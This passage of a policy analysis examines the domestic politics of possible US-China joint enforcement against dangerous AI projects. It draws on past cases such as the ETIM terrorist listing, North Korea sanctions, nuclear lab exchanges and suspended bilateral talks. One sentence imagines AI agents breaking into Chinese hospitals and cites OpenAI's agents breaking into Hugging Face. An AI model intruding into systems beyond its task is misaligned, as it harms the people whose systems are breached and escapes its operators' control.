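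The September meeting produced a small deal with a grand ceremony, which was evidently received well enough in China. The main announcement was a two-month extension of the trade truce, although Chinese negotiators had wanted one or two years, according to the China scholar Xulio Ríos. In *Diplomacia entusiasta*, Ríos (2026) observed that Chinese commentators struggled to say what was constructive about the meeting and dwelt on symbols instead. A blog run by the state broadcaster praised Trump for using "gung-ho", an English word that comes from the name of China's wartime industrial cooperatives. On social media, people saw the red carpet in Washington as recognition of China's restored place in the world, according to Koetse (2026) in *Red Carpet, Pandas, and Power*.

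Chinese commentators showed Trump less respect after the American midterms in November. The hashtag "Trump Total Defeat" passed 70 million views on Weibo, while the foreign ministry called the vote a US domestic affair (DNA India's *'Trump Total Defeat' trends on Weibo with 70 million views*). Xinhua limited itself to an explainer quoting American opinion on the changed balance of power in Washington. A columnist for the nationalist website Guancha was surprised that Republicans had lost even Texas and Kansas. The columnist mocked Trump's tantrum over the 2020 result but found him unexpectedly magnanimous this time for conceding the same day and congratulating the Democrats. Some users thought that Trump's continued influence served Beijing's interests, and repeated the old joke that he is a builder of the Chinese nation (UA.News' *Democrats win control of both chambers of the US Congress*).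 People who see Trump this way have no reason to object if Xi makes a deal with him. A Democratic successor who works more closely with America's allies might get a colder reception.

After the Shenzhen summit, the top topic on Weibo was the "fruitful results" of a three-way meeting of Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin, and Elon Musk's visit to his Shanghai car factory came second, according to The Straits Times' *China paints Xi as maker of historic talks with Trump, Putin*. That ranking is weak evidence of spontaneous opinion, since censors and platform managers influence what trends. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in "How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression" (2013) that censors left much criticism online but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets. If censors still work that way, many complaints about a pact with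 Washington could appear online without threatening the leadership.

### What would anger people about joint enforcement, and what would calm them

If the two governments shut down the criminal group's data centre, whether Beijing looked like America's deputy would depend largely on how they announced it. If both capitals published the same statement at the same hour, and Chinese police described how many Chinese hospitals and banks they had protected, the operation would look like a joint success by equals. Washington would lose almost nothing by agreeing to this wording, though an American president facing a hawkish Congress would want to claim the lead. The statement could borrow language from the Global Times' account of Trump's return from Shenzhen, in which observers called for "equality, respect and mutual benefit" (Shen and Wang, 2026, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling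 continued positive momentum in ties*).

Chinese audiences have applauded police work abroad when Chinese people were the victims. *No More Bets*, a film about workers trapped in an overseas scam compound, was one of the biggest hits of 2023, and that autumn Chinese police publicised the return of thousands of fraud suspects from Myanmar. The public would see a joint operation with the United States differently, but the leadership could still justify one more easily against a group that had robbed Chinese pensioners than against one that had only attacked American power companies.

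The Chinese public's reaction would also depend on which country hosted the data centre. The Tsinghua respondents liked Pakistan, Malaysia and Singapore better than most neighbours, and Myanmar, India and the Philippines less. The Carter Center's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* finds that ties to the United States do most to explain which neighbours the Chinese public favours. If Beijing put pressure on Pakistan at Washington's request, it would probably offend people at home, but the same pressure on the Philippines might not. Beijing's diplomats would worry about both cases, because smaller governments judge for themselves how China treats them.

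The identity of the accused could cause more trouble than the location. *From "Pure Love Warrior" to Political Victim* (Koetse, 2026) describes how Chinese internet users reacted to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang in November. They first discussed how he had wronged his family, but came to see him as a victim of Washington power struggles and anti-Asian feeling, even though he is an American citizen born in Taiwan. If American agents named a Chinese engineer as the group's leader, many people online might side with him.

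Public opinion can restrain leaders only on matters the public hears about. An incident hotline would be public but would attract little interest. Intelligence sharing would be secret, and Xi could do it without public backlash unless somebody leaked it. A leak would most likely come from the United States, because congressional committees can publish documents and Chinese censors can only slow their spread. Beijing therefore cares how well Washington keeps secrets, and may prefer parallel action under Chinese law. For the kind of limited deal that the Party's security bodies might accept, public anger looks like a weaker barrier than those bodies' desire for secrecy. Public anger would be a much stronger barrier to a joint strike, which nobody could hide.

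An accident could change all this quickly. If AI agents built on an American model broke into Chinese hospitals by mistake, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many Chinese people might refuse to believe it was a mistake, as most of Zhao's students did in 1999. Public opposition to cooperation would then peak just as the two governments most needed each other's help. Weiss's theory suggests that Washington should watch how Beijing handles the anger in those first days. If censors let it spread and police let people gather outside the US embassy, Beijing would be making it harder for itself to cooperate. If they quickly stopped both, Beijing would probably be keeping cooperation possible.

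## Choosing whom to act against

Opposition to joint enforcement in either country would depend heavily on whose project the two governments wanted to stop. The criminal group in the hypothetical case is a nearly ideal target, because no voters, investors or friendly governments would defend it. If the project belonged to a Korean company or a Russian institute, people who have never followed AI policy would join the argument because they care about Korea or Russia.

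### Five possible targets

Neither government has published a list of possible targets, so most entries in the table are inferences from how Congress and Beijing have treated similar cases. An open-weight developer is one that publishes its models' weights.

| Target | Likely objection in Congress | Likely objection in Beijing | Who could veto | How the target's friends would lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
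| Criminal or terrorist group | Beijing might pass off dissidents as terrorists | Americans would learn about Chinese networks | Host government; either security service | Hardly at all, unless the group has a political cause |
| Company in a US-allied country | Washington would side with Beijing against a friend | Little, unless the company has Chinese partners | The allied government | Its embassy, investors and American suppliers would call members of Congress |
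| Project in Russia | Beijing would enforce the deal only for show | China would help Washington weaken a partner | Xi; Moscow | Putin would speak to Xi directly |
| Open-weight developer | Free speech; harm to American start-ups | Damage to China's campaign for open AI | American courts; Xi | Users and civil liberties groups would sue and campaign |
| Project in Taiwan | A joint operation would support Beijing's claim to the island | Asking Taipei for consent would treat it as a government | Taipei; either capital | Taiwan's many supporters in Congress would act unprompted |

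Allied governments have resisted American action against their companies before. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European firms that used American technology. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the pipeline contracts, and Reagan dropped the sanctions in November. An ally would have more reason to resist if Washington were acting with Beijing. Members of Congress would probably take the ally's side. A Senate resolution introduced in May by two Democrats and a Republican called for supporting allies and keeping America's lead in AI, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. lawmakers propose China threat resolution ahead of Trump-Xi summit*.

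Taiwan is an even harder case. Beijing claims authority over Taiwanese criminals wherever they are, and in April 2016 it persuaded Kenya to send 45 Taiwanese fraud suspects to the mainland over Taipei's protests. American officials could not help Beijing do anything similar in Taiwan without angering nearly everyone in Congress.

Open-weight developers have less support from voters, but they can go to court. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, open-source software for hiding cryptocurrency transfers that North Korean hackers had used. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase funded a lawsuit by several users. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not block code that nobody owned or controlled, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later. A developer who had published a dangerous AI model would find similar backers, and by the time the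 case reached court, thousands of people might already have copies of the model.

Washington may not need Beijing's help with some of these targets. It could ask an ally or Taipei to close a project under local law, and would want little from China except perhaps that it speak to Chinese suppliers. A joint operation is most useful in a country where neither power can get a project closed alone.

### How a Uyghur group came to be on an American list

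The two governments have agreed on a common enemy before, and Congress later investigated how they chose it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington wanted China's votes in the UN Security Council and its intelligence on al-Qaeda. Beijing wanted other governments to accept that it also faced terrorists among the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang. *Testimony of Shirley Kan* (Kan 2009) described Washington's dilemma as how to get China's support "without being complicit in China's crackdown against Uighurs".

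In December 2001 the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, Francis Taylor, said in Beijing that the United States did not regard "East Turkestan" forces as terrorists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation*. East Turkestan is many Uyghurs' name for Xinjiang. Eight months later, after further talks, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage visited Beijing, where he announced that Washington had listed one such group, the East Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM), as a terrorist organization and thanked China for its support in the Security Council. The listing froze any assets the group had under American control. The United States, China, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan also asked the United Nations to list it. China had already agreed to let the FBI open an office in Beijing, and the first agent arrived that September.

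The evidence against ETIM came partly from Beijing. In January 2002 the Chinese government blamed unnamed "East Turkistan terrorist forces" for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths. When the US Treasury explained the listing that September, it attributed the same totals to ETIM alone. Bill Delahunt, a Massachusetts Democrat, displayed the two texts on posters at the House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing *Exploring the Nature of Uighur Nationalism* (2009).

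Randall Schriver, Armitage's former chief of staff, told the hearing that the State Department had also relied on American information. He said officials had refused Beijing's repeated requests to list many other groups because they considered Chinese information unreliable. He added that President Bush had turned down a direct request from Hu Jintao, then China's leader, to hand over Uyghur prisoners. Sean Roberts, an anthropologist who had spent years in Uyghur communities, answered that ETIM had been a small group without outside support. He thought the listing had helped China escape criticism as it stepped up repression.

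ETIM was probably real but much weaker than Washington had claimed. According to the Congressional Research Service, one Uyghur detainee, Hozaifa Parhat, said he had seen its leader at a camp in Afghanistan. In February 2009, however, an American appeals court said the government had not shown enough evidence that the group was associated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban.

### Chinese interrogators at Guantánamo

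The listing helped justify the detention of 22 Uyghurs whom American forces had sent to Guantánamo Bay from Afghanistan and Pakistan. In September 2002, the Pentagon let a Chinese delegation visit the prison for seven to ten days and required the men to meet Chinese agents, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Delahunt's *Delahunt Hearing* (2009). The Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, told Congress in June 2008 that American interrogators had worked with the Chinese visitors and had woken Uyghurs every 15 minutes the night before the questioning. The detainees said the Americans had also given the delegation files on the men and their families.

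Delahunt and Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, asked to meet the detainees, and the Pentagon refused. In July 2009 they and other members pressed a Pentagon official to explain why Chinese officers had reportedly seen prisoners whom Congress could not visit, as ABC News' *Lawmakers Blast Obama "No-Visit" Gitmo Policy* (2009) reported. Rohrabacher thought the Bush administration had held the Uyghurs to appease China. Members of Congress might react the same way if they learned that American officials had given the Chinese government files on an AI group whose members turned out to be exiles.

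But Congress did not agree on what to do with the prisoners. Frank Wolf, who in 2011 wrote the ban on NASA and the White House science office working with China, had condemned China's crackdown on Uyghurs in 2008. But in May 2009 he warned the House that the administration was about to release "these terrorists" into American neighbourhoods (Wolf (2009), in *Guantanamo Bay's Uyghur Detainees*). The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, raised similar fears. Within weeks Congress barred spending to release any Guantánamo prisoner into the United States.

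By then the Justice Department had conceded that none of the remaining Uyghurs was an enemy combatant, and a judge had ordered their release, though an appeals court blocked the order. American diplomats approached more than 100 countries, many of which did not want to anger Beijing. Albania, Bermuda, Palau, Switzerland and El Salvador took some of the men, and the last three left for Slovakia in December 2013. Withdrawing even a weak accusation is politically risky, because the politician who frees a suspect takes the blame for anything that suspect does later.

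Washington took longer to correct the listing itself. On 20 October 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo removed ETIM from the Terrorist Exclusion List, which keeps members of listed groups out of the country, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China’s Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown*. His department said it had seen no credible evidence for more than a decade that ETIM still existed. Chinese officials accused the United States of a "two-faced approach" to terrorism, according to the American Security Project's *China, ETIM, and the Politics of Terrorist Designation Lists*.

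Pompeo's order left the original 2002 listing in place because the United States was still bound by the UN listing, according to the U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020*. The UN committee works by consensus, so China, as a member, can block ETIM's removal. American officials therefore had to keep sanctions on a group they had concluded no longer existed. A joint list of AI projects could avoid this problem if each name expired after, say, six months unless both governments renewed it.

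### What happened when China put pressure on North Korea

The UN sanctions that China negotiated with the Americans in 2016 and 2017 hit its own treaty ally, North Korea. In 2017, North Korea conducted its sixth nuclear test and 23 missile test launches, according to Kile's *International non-proliferation sanctions against North Korea*. The August 2017 resolution banned all its exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood, according to the Lowy Institute's *New sanctions spark China North Korea diplomatic row*. A joint operation against a Russian project would be a similar test for China.

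Chinese leaders had disagreed about North Korea for years. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President Hu Jintao edited China's public statement himself because no other leader dared take responsibility, according to China Policy's *debating North Korea*. Three years later, a Party meeting on foreign affairs rejected a cut in oil and food supplies to the country for fear of a collapse in Pyongyang.

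By 2017 Chinese scholars were arguing in public about policy towards North Korea. The historian Shen Zhihua called the country a "latent enemy" in a speech that March, and censors left it online. Later that year Jia Qingguo, a dean at Peking University, urged Beijing to start planning with Washington and Seoul for a war or a collapse of the regime, including who would secure the North's nuclear weapons. Zhu Zhihua, a little-known scholar and former public security official, called these ideas nonsense and accused Jia of being pro-American. Jia told him to stop treating experts as suspects. The researcher Anny Boc, writing in The Diplomat (*China's North Korea Debate*, 2017), took the quarrel as a sign that the limits on debate had loosened, although state media still leaned towards Zhu's side.

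Zhu's camp argued that Washington was using North Korea's weapons as a pretext to contain China. Its main evidence was an American missile defence system in South Korea, whose radar, it said, could reach far into China. It also warned that cutting off North Korea's oil would make China the scapegoat for a chaotic collapse there, and that sanctions were hurting China's north-eastern provinces. Shen and Jia's side replied that North Korea's weapons were bringing American forces closer. Opponents of pressure on Russia could reuse most of Zhu's arguments, but supporters would find it harder to reuse Jia's unless the Russian project threatened China too.

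The Party made the sanctions acceptable at home mainly by saying little about them. Sino-NK's *Chinese Discourse on the New North Korea Sanctions* (2017) reports that when the Security Council added more in September 2017, the foreign ministry responded with three paragraphs and official media published very few commentaries. Chinese readers saw more about American military drills than about the sanctions. This approach would work less well for a deal with Trump, because members of Congress would see Chinese newspapers blaming America for a problem the two countries were supposed to be solving together.

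China's enforcement was uneven at first. Its trade with North Korea grew 10.5 percent in the first half of 2017, to $2.55 billion, according to a CNBC report carried in FPRI's *Associate Scholar Benjamin Katzeff Silberstein Quoted by CNBC on Chinese North Korea* (2017). Beijing said the growth came from goods the sanctions did not cover. According to RAND's *China's Reluctance on Sanctions Enforcement in North Korea* (2018), Trump reacted angrily at the end of 2017 to a South Korean report that China might have sold the North oil illegally, which Beijing denied. But Chinese customs figures for 2018 showed imports from North Korea down 88 percent. If those figures are right, China put real pressure on its ally for a while.

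The pressure did not last. Kim Jong Un met Xi in March 2018 and Trump in June, and the threat of war receded as a trade war began between Washington and Beijing. In December 2019, China and Russia proposed lifting several of the bans. China's UN ambassador asked again in October 2021, a day after his American counterpart had called for stricter enforcement (Chung 2021, *China calls for loosening North Korea sanctions despite recent missile tests*). China and Russia vetoed new sanctions in May 2022. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored existing sanctions, and China abstained.

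Two years of partial cooperation would be enough to stop a single training run, but not to keep a determined state from starting another. North Korea has kept its weapons. China also had more power over North Korea than it has over Russia, because it accounts for nearly all of North Korea's foreign trade. Russia could veto any Security Council resolution, so China would have to act against it openly and without UN approval.

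### The fear that Beijing would name dissidents

In December 2003, China's Ministry of Public Security published its first list of terrorists, which named ETIM and three other Uyghur organisations. By 2010 Washington had listed none of those three. One of them, the World Uyghur Youth Congress, merged with another group in 2004 to form the World Uyghur Congress, which held its general assembly in the US Capitol's visitor centre in May 2009. Six members of Congress spoke there. Beijing is therefore likely to propose organisations with supporters in Congress for any joint list.

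Beijing also presses other countries to hand over exiles. Cambodia deported 20 Uyghur asylum seekers to China in December 2009, although senior American officials had asked it not to. The United States responded by suspending a shipment of 200 trucks and trailers to Cambodia. The following June, Chinese police announced that three of the deported Uyghurs were terrorists. Joint enforcement would often require the United States and China to press a host government together. If Beijing had misdescribed the target, American diplomats would be helping to secure the kind of handover for which the United States had punished Cambodia.

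AI would give Beijing new labels for people it wants to act against. The U.S. State Department said in its report for 2020 that China's unclear definition of "cyber terrorism" raised human rights concerns. The security minister Chen Yixin worries most about AI-generated political rumours. Exiles who adapt a free model to translate banned news into Uyghur, or to help people get round China's internet controls, could fit his description of a danger. Congress has for years funded software that helps people get round those controls.

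On 21 September 2026, before Xi's visit to Washington, Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative James McGovern led Democrats in sending two letters on political prisoners and China's harassment of critics overseas (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Ahead of Xi’s Visit to the United States, Merkley & McGovern Urge* (2026)). The next day, a Uyghur exile group urged Trump to confront Xi over what it called genocide (IANS's *Exiled East Turkistan authorities urge Trump to confront Xi over ‘ongoing genocide’* (2026)).

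The Merkley resolution that Republican senators blocked during the visit was probably the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 226* (2025), though IANS gave no number for it. *S. Res. 226* had two Republican co-sponsors, Dan Sullivan and John Curtis, and had cleared the Foreign Relations Committee in October 2025. The resolution was nonbinding, and its opponents may simply have wanted to avoid embarrassing Trump in front of his guest.

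Republicans seem willing to postpone a protest over human rights, but they might not put human rights aside for a deal Trump wanted. In May, on the eve of his Beijing summit, the House voted 414–0 to urge him to seek the release of five people detained in China, including Gulshan Abbas, a Uyghur doctor (Güldoğan 2026, *US House passes resolution urging Trump to press Xi on release of*). A joint operation that had harmed someone like her would be much harder for Republicans to defend. Merkley will need to reintroduce his resolution when the new Congress meets in January, and his own party will then decide whether the Senate votes on it.

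### Beijing's fear for Chinese firms' partners

Beijing likewise fears that Washington would use a joint list to hold back companies that do business with Chinese firms. In August, China Daily ran the headline *US blacklisting slammed as destructive bullying*. In November, the Commerce Department blacklisted data centre firms, including Megaspeed, in South-East Asia, where Chinese companies rent much of the computing power they cannot buy. Washington could describe its next such case as a dangerous third-party project and ask for Beijing's help.

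In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. If American officials applied the same reasoning to a joint list, a Malaysian or Saudi project might become suspect partly because it ran on Chinese hardware.

China's experience over North Korea could strengthen this suspicion. In August 2016, American prosecutors took evidence to Beijing about Dandong Hongxiang, a Chinese trading company that they suspected of helping the North's weapons programme. Chinese police opened their own investigation, so the two countries were at first acting in parallel against a private company. In late September, the United States charged and sanctioned the company, and China's foreign ministry objected to foreign governments applying their laws to Chinese firms. The following year, the US Treasury cut off a second Chinese company, the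 Bank of Dandong, from the American financial system. American officials could reply that sanctions on North Korea would have had little effect if Chinese firms were free to evade them.

Each government could protect itself by rejecting any name it could not confirm with its own evidence. The list would then contain only targets that both sides believed were dangerous, and there might be very few. The governments would be tempted to trade. Washington might agree to list an exile group that it doubted was dangerous in return for action against a chip smuggler whom Beijing would rather ignore. Critics of the ETIM listing believe that such a trade took place in 2002, and Schriver denies it. Because of that suspicion, members of Congress were still holding hearings seven years later.

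Describing targets by what they do would also help. A list could cover anyone training a model to break into power grids or design pathogens, and exclude anyone accused only of what their model says. Beijing could not then use the list for political ends, and Washington could not add a company for using Huawei chips. But officials would still have to decide whether a group met the description, and much of the evidence would be secret.

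### Whether an easy case would lead to harder ones

Action against a criminal gang that had extorted money from hospitals in both countries would meet the least domestic resistance. Members of Congress would have no reason to defend the gang, and the Party could present the operation as protection for Chinese patients. A terrorist group would be a riskier target because the two governments disagree far more often about who is a terrorist than about who is an extortionist. American hawks would object to sharing intelligence even for an operation against the gang, so parallel action would be safer than a joint raid.

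Supporters can argue that a first success would make later ones easier, since officials would know each other and each side would have seen the other keep its word. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, took on harder targets over time. Rich countries founded it in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering money. It added terrorist finance after September 2001 and later covered money for nuclear weapons. China joined in 2007. In February 2020, with a Chinese official as its president, it called on its members to reimpose financial countermeasures on Iran, one of China's partners.

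After 2002, the United States and China had an FBI office in Beijing, talks on terrorist finance and a promise to meet twice a year to discuss counterterrorism. Yet in 2005 a senior American official was still saying that the two countries "can do more together", and in 2010 the Congressional Research Service judged their cooperation limited. The State Department's 2020 report accused China of using counterterrorism as a pretext for genocide. The two governments agreed about al-Qaeda but not about the Uyghurs, because the Uyghur dispute involved Beijing's control of its own territory and a people whom many Americans wanted to protect.

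An AI partnership could stall in the same way. Closing a gang's data centre would show that both governments could act quickly when nobody objected, but it would give little evidence of whether Beijing would cut off a Russian laboratory, or whether Congress would let a president act against an open-weight developer with American users. Each government might also expect the other to repay its help with the gang by accepting a more political target next.

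The Financial Action Task Force also had an advantage that a purely bilateral deal would lack, because its members first agreed on rules for their own banks and then used those rules to judge everyone else. The equivalent for AI would be the federal safety rules that Trump has rejected, along with matching Chinese rules. Without them, a government that received a joint demand to close a project could ask why the two leading AI powers were exempt.

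## Keeping the deal alive through scandals, crises and changes of power

Closing one gang's data centre might take six weeks, but a standing arrangement to watch for others would have to last for years, through disputes unrelated to AI. Washington and Beijing have set up and lost several kinds of technical cooperation since the 1990s, so there is a record of what ends such work and how long it takes to restart.

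### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

American and Chinese nuclear scientists began visiting each other in the 1970s, and both sides learned from the visits. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a Washington banquet in January 1979 at which Harold Agnew, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang that he was interested in "defense science". Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. The contact led to an invitation, and on a later trip Agnew toured China's nuclear test site and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse.

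According to Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), the formal programme began with a July 1994 request from Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, to the Energy Department. It ran from 1995 to 1998. One part dealt with guarding nuclear material. In another, scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories studied how to verify arms control treaties, the kind of work that Khanna's AI treaty or the 17 senators' "technological verification" would need.

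In June 1998 the House set up a committee under Christopher Cox to examine American satellite companies' dealings with China. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved their report unanimously and published a declassified version on 25 May 1999. *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, the summary of the nuclear findings, alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads. According to the committee, China had combined espionage with reviews of unclassified publications and "extensive interactions with scientists" from the American laboratories. This wording made the laboratories' scientific exchanges with China look like part of the theft.

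American intelligence agencies had been more cautious a month earlier. They agreed that China had obtained warhead secrets by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But they could not tell how much of China's progress came from spying and how much from open sources, conversations or its own research, and they had not yet seen any effect on its deployed weapons.

Four other critics, including Alastair Iain Johnston, went further in an assessment published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation in December 1999, accusing the committee of factual errors and unsupported conclusions. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the committee, replied with a list of 50 errors in their essays. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for much of this period, still thinks the story of a "grand theft" understates what Chinese scientists could do by themselves.

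The Livermore laboratory answered the charge against the exchanges in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), arguing that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the start and that the benefits were only beginning when the government suspended the work. Livermore was defending its own programme, but the dates support its account. Investigators thought China had obtained the most alarming design secrets, those of the W-88 warhead, between 1984 and 1992, before the programme existed.

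The FBI suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American physicist at Los Alamos, of passing on the W-88 secrets. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he spent nine months in solitary confinement on 59 counts of mishandling secret data and was released in September 2000 after pleading guilty to one. The judge apologised to him. The exchanges did not resume after the case collapsed.

Beijing suspended official arms control talks in May 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Diplomats resumed those talks in July 2000, but exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories did not restart. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the exchanges to restart with less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

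The wider relationship recovered quickly, and the two governments signed their trade agreement that November. Washington gave up the programme that the committee had identified as a source of leaks and kept the part of the relationship that American companies wanted. Joint AI enforcement could be dropped in the same way, because it would involve regular contact between technical staff and produce no sales. Any Chinese advance in hacking or detection could also later look like something the Americans had taught.

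### The Nvidia scandal of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who is not related to him. She had run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Four days later the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed she was a Chinese spy, and that Marco Rubio had told Trump so in May. Reuters could not confirm that account, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026).

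Huang resigned on 12 November. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed for his return, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. By early December, investigators and witnesses had settled some matters but not the most serious ones.

| Admitted or officially stated | Alleged or disputed |
|---|---|
| The affair lasted from late 2024 to early 2026 | Chinese intelligence recruited Alice Huang; Beijing denies it |
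| Huang left his phone and other devices in a room with her, by a lawmaker's account of his testimony | Somebody copied what was on them; Huang says he had no reason to think so |
| Huang believes that smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China | Megaspeed diverted chips, or Nvidia knew of it |
| Singapore's police warned her for giving them information she knew was inaccurate | She broke Singapore's law on customs declarations; police found too little evidence |

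The US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said on the day of the resignation that his department had not decided whether she was a spy. CNN reported the same day that intelligence officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence. Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told senators that he had never given her sensitive information (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's testimony angered members of both parties. On 1 December he answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours before leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of Foreign Affairs, accused him of "willful blindness" and said he kept answering that he did not know or could not recall, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Two days later senators from both parties attacked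 him in public, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

The inquiry now also covers the administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department approves chip exports, is due to answer questions in private on 17 December. Gregory Meeks wants to hear from Lutnick and Rubio once he chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*. Jensen Huang testified that the White House had asked Nvidia for $25 million towards Trump's ballroom and had advised him on his testimony. Moolenaar's committee was already asking in mid-November whether Alice Huang had influenced American export policy through him, but no one has published evidence that she did.

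The administration responded before it knew the answer, issuing a Commerce Department rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad on 16 November, as Trump set off for China. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, a sign of how far Commerce had lost the argument over chips. Exporters now need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that gives a company based in China more than 12 million units of processing performance, a quantity explained in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, calculated from the chip's published speed. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

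Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November but still held the summit. Xi broke with his usual practice by meeting Trump at the airport, and the Chinese account of their talks did not mention Nvidia or chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

The relationship's survival in 2026 is weak evidence that it can now withstand a spy scandal. The trade deal survived in 1999 too, and in 2026 Congress had no technical programme to shut down, since the incident channel existed only in principle. If American and Chinese engineers had been meeting every month to compare lists of suspicious data centres, the committees would have asked for their messages as well as Huang's. Trump's defence of Huang also protected the summit, and Republicans in Congress might have been less patient with a Democratic president.

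### What happened to talks in 2022, 2023 and 2024

Beijing suspends talks to punish Washington, usually over Taiwan. On 5 August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taipei, the foreign ministry cancelled three series of military talks. It also suspended cooperation on climate, drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. The police cooperation was the closest thing the two countries had to joint enforcement against private criminals, and Beijing suspended it over a visit unrelated to crime.

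| What Beijing stopped in August 2022 | When it restarted | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022, when Biden and Xi met in Bali | 3 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024, in Washington | 17 months |
| Drug cooperation | January 2024, first meeting of a new working group | 18 months |
| Talks on military safety at sea | April 2024, in Honolulu | 20 months |
| Contact between regional commanders | September 2024, by video | 25 months |

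Every channel resumed in some form, each time after the presidents had met. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military and drug talks in California in November 2023. In return for the drug talks, the Commerce Department removed a Chinese police forensics institute from its Entity List, where it had been since 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. Republicans objected, and they would regularly have occasion to object again if Washington had to make a concession to restart an AI partnership after each quarrel.

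Personnel also affected whether the two militaries talked. China's defence minister in 2023, Li Shangfu, had been under American sanctions since 2018, and Beijing would not let him meet his American counterpart while the sanctions were in place. Xi dismissed Li that October for reasons unconnected with Washington, which made it easier to resume military talks.

The balloon crisis interrupted the recovery in relations that had begun in Bali. In early February 2023 Americans learned that a large Chinese balloon was drifting over the country, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing that was due within days. A fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. Five days later the House voted 419–0 to condemn China's violation of American sovereignty, with even the members most in favour of engagement voting yes. Blinken made the trip in June, four and a half months late.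 Later that month the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States.

Blinken, not Congress, postponed the visit, because photographs of him smiling in Beijing that week would have been very hard to defend. The House resolution had no legal force. Domestic politics could stop a joint operation in the same way, without a vote in Congress.

Beijing's third suspension, in July 2024, stopped consultations on nuclear arms control, a subject much closer to AI safety. Beijing cited American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held one round, in November 2023, with Sun Xiaobo, now China's coordinator for AI affairs, leading the Chinese side. They held no second round before Biden left office, although he and Xi agreed on their nuclear statement in Lima four months after the suspension. Beijing evidently found it easier to keep up a one-sentence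 statement by the two leaders than regular meetings of experts.

A dispute over Taiwan could interrupt AI work in the same way. Senate Democrats have been pressing Trump to deliver security assistance to the island, and the analyst George Chen told The Straits Times that a push from Congress for more arms sales could strain the truce between Trump and Xi. Some of the members most willing to talk to Beijing about AI therefore also support assistance that could lead Beijing to stop talking, though they may think Taiwan's defence is worth that risk.

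In the hypothetical case, even the shortest gap in the table would be too long. If an arms package led Beijing to suspend cooperation in the second week of the group's training run, the group would finish the model about two months before the channel reopened.

### Trump, Xi and whoever comes next

Trump and Xi's friendship did not protect cooperation against hackers during Trump's first term. At Trump's Florida estate in April 2017, they set up four new dialogues, including one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. It absorbed an earlier series of meetings on cybercrime, which had produced a hotline under Obama, and met once, that October. A trade war followed in 2018, and in July 2020 Washington closed China's consulate in Houston. The two leaders now seem more committed to stability than they were then. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going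 to have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

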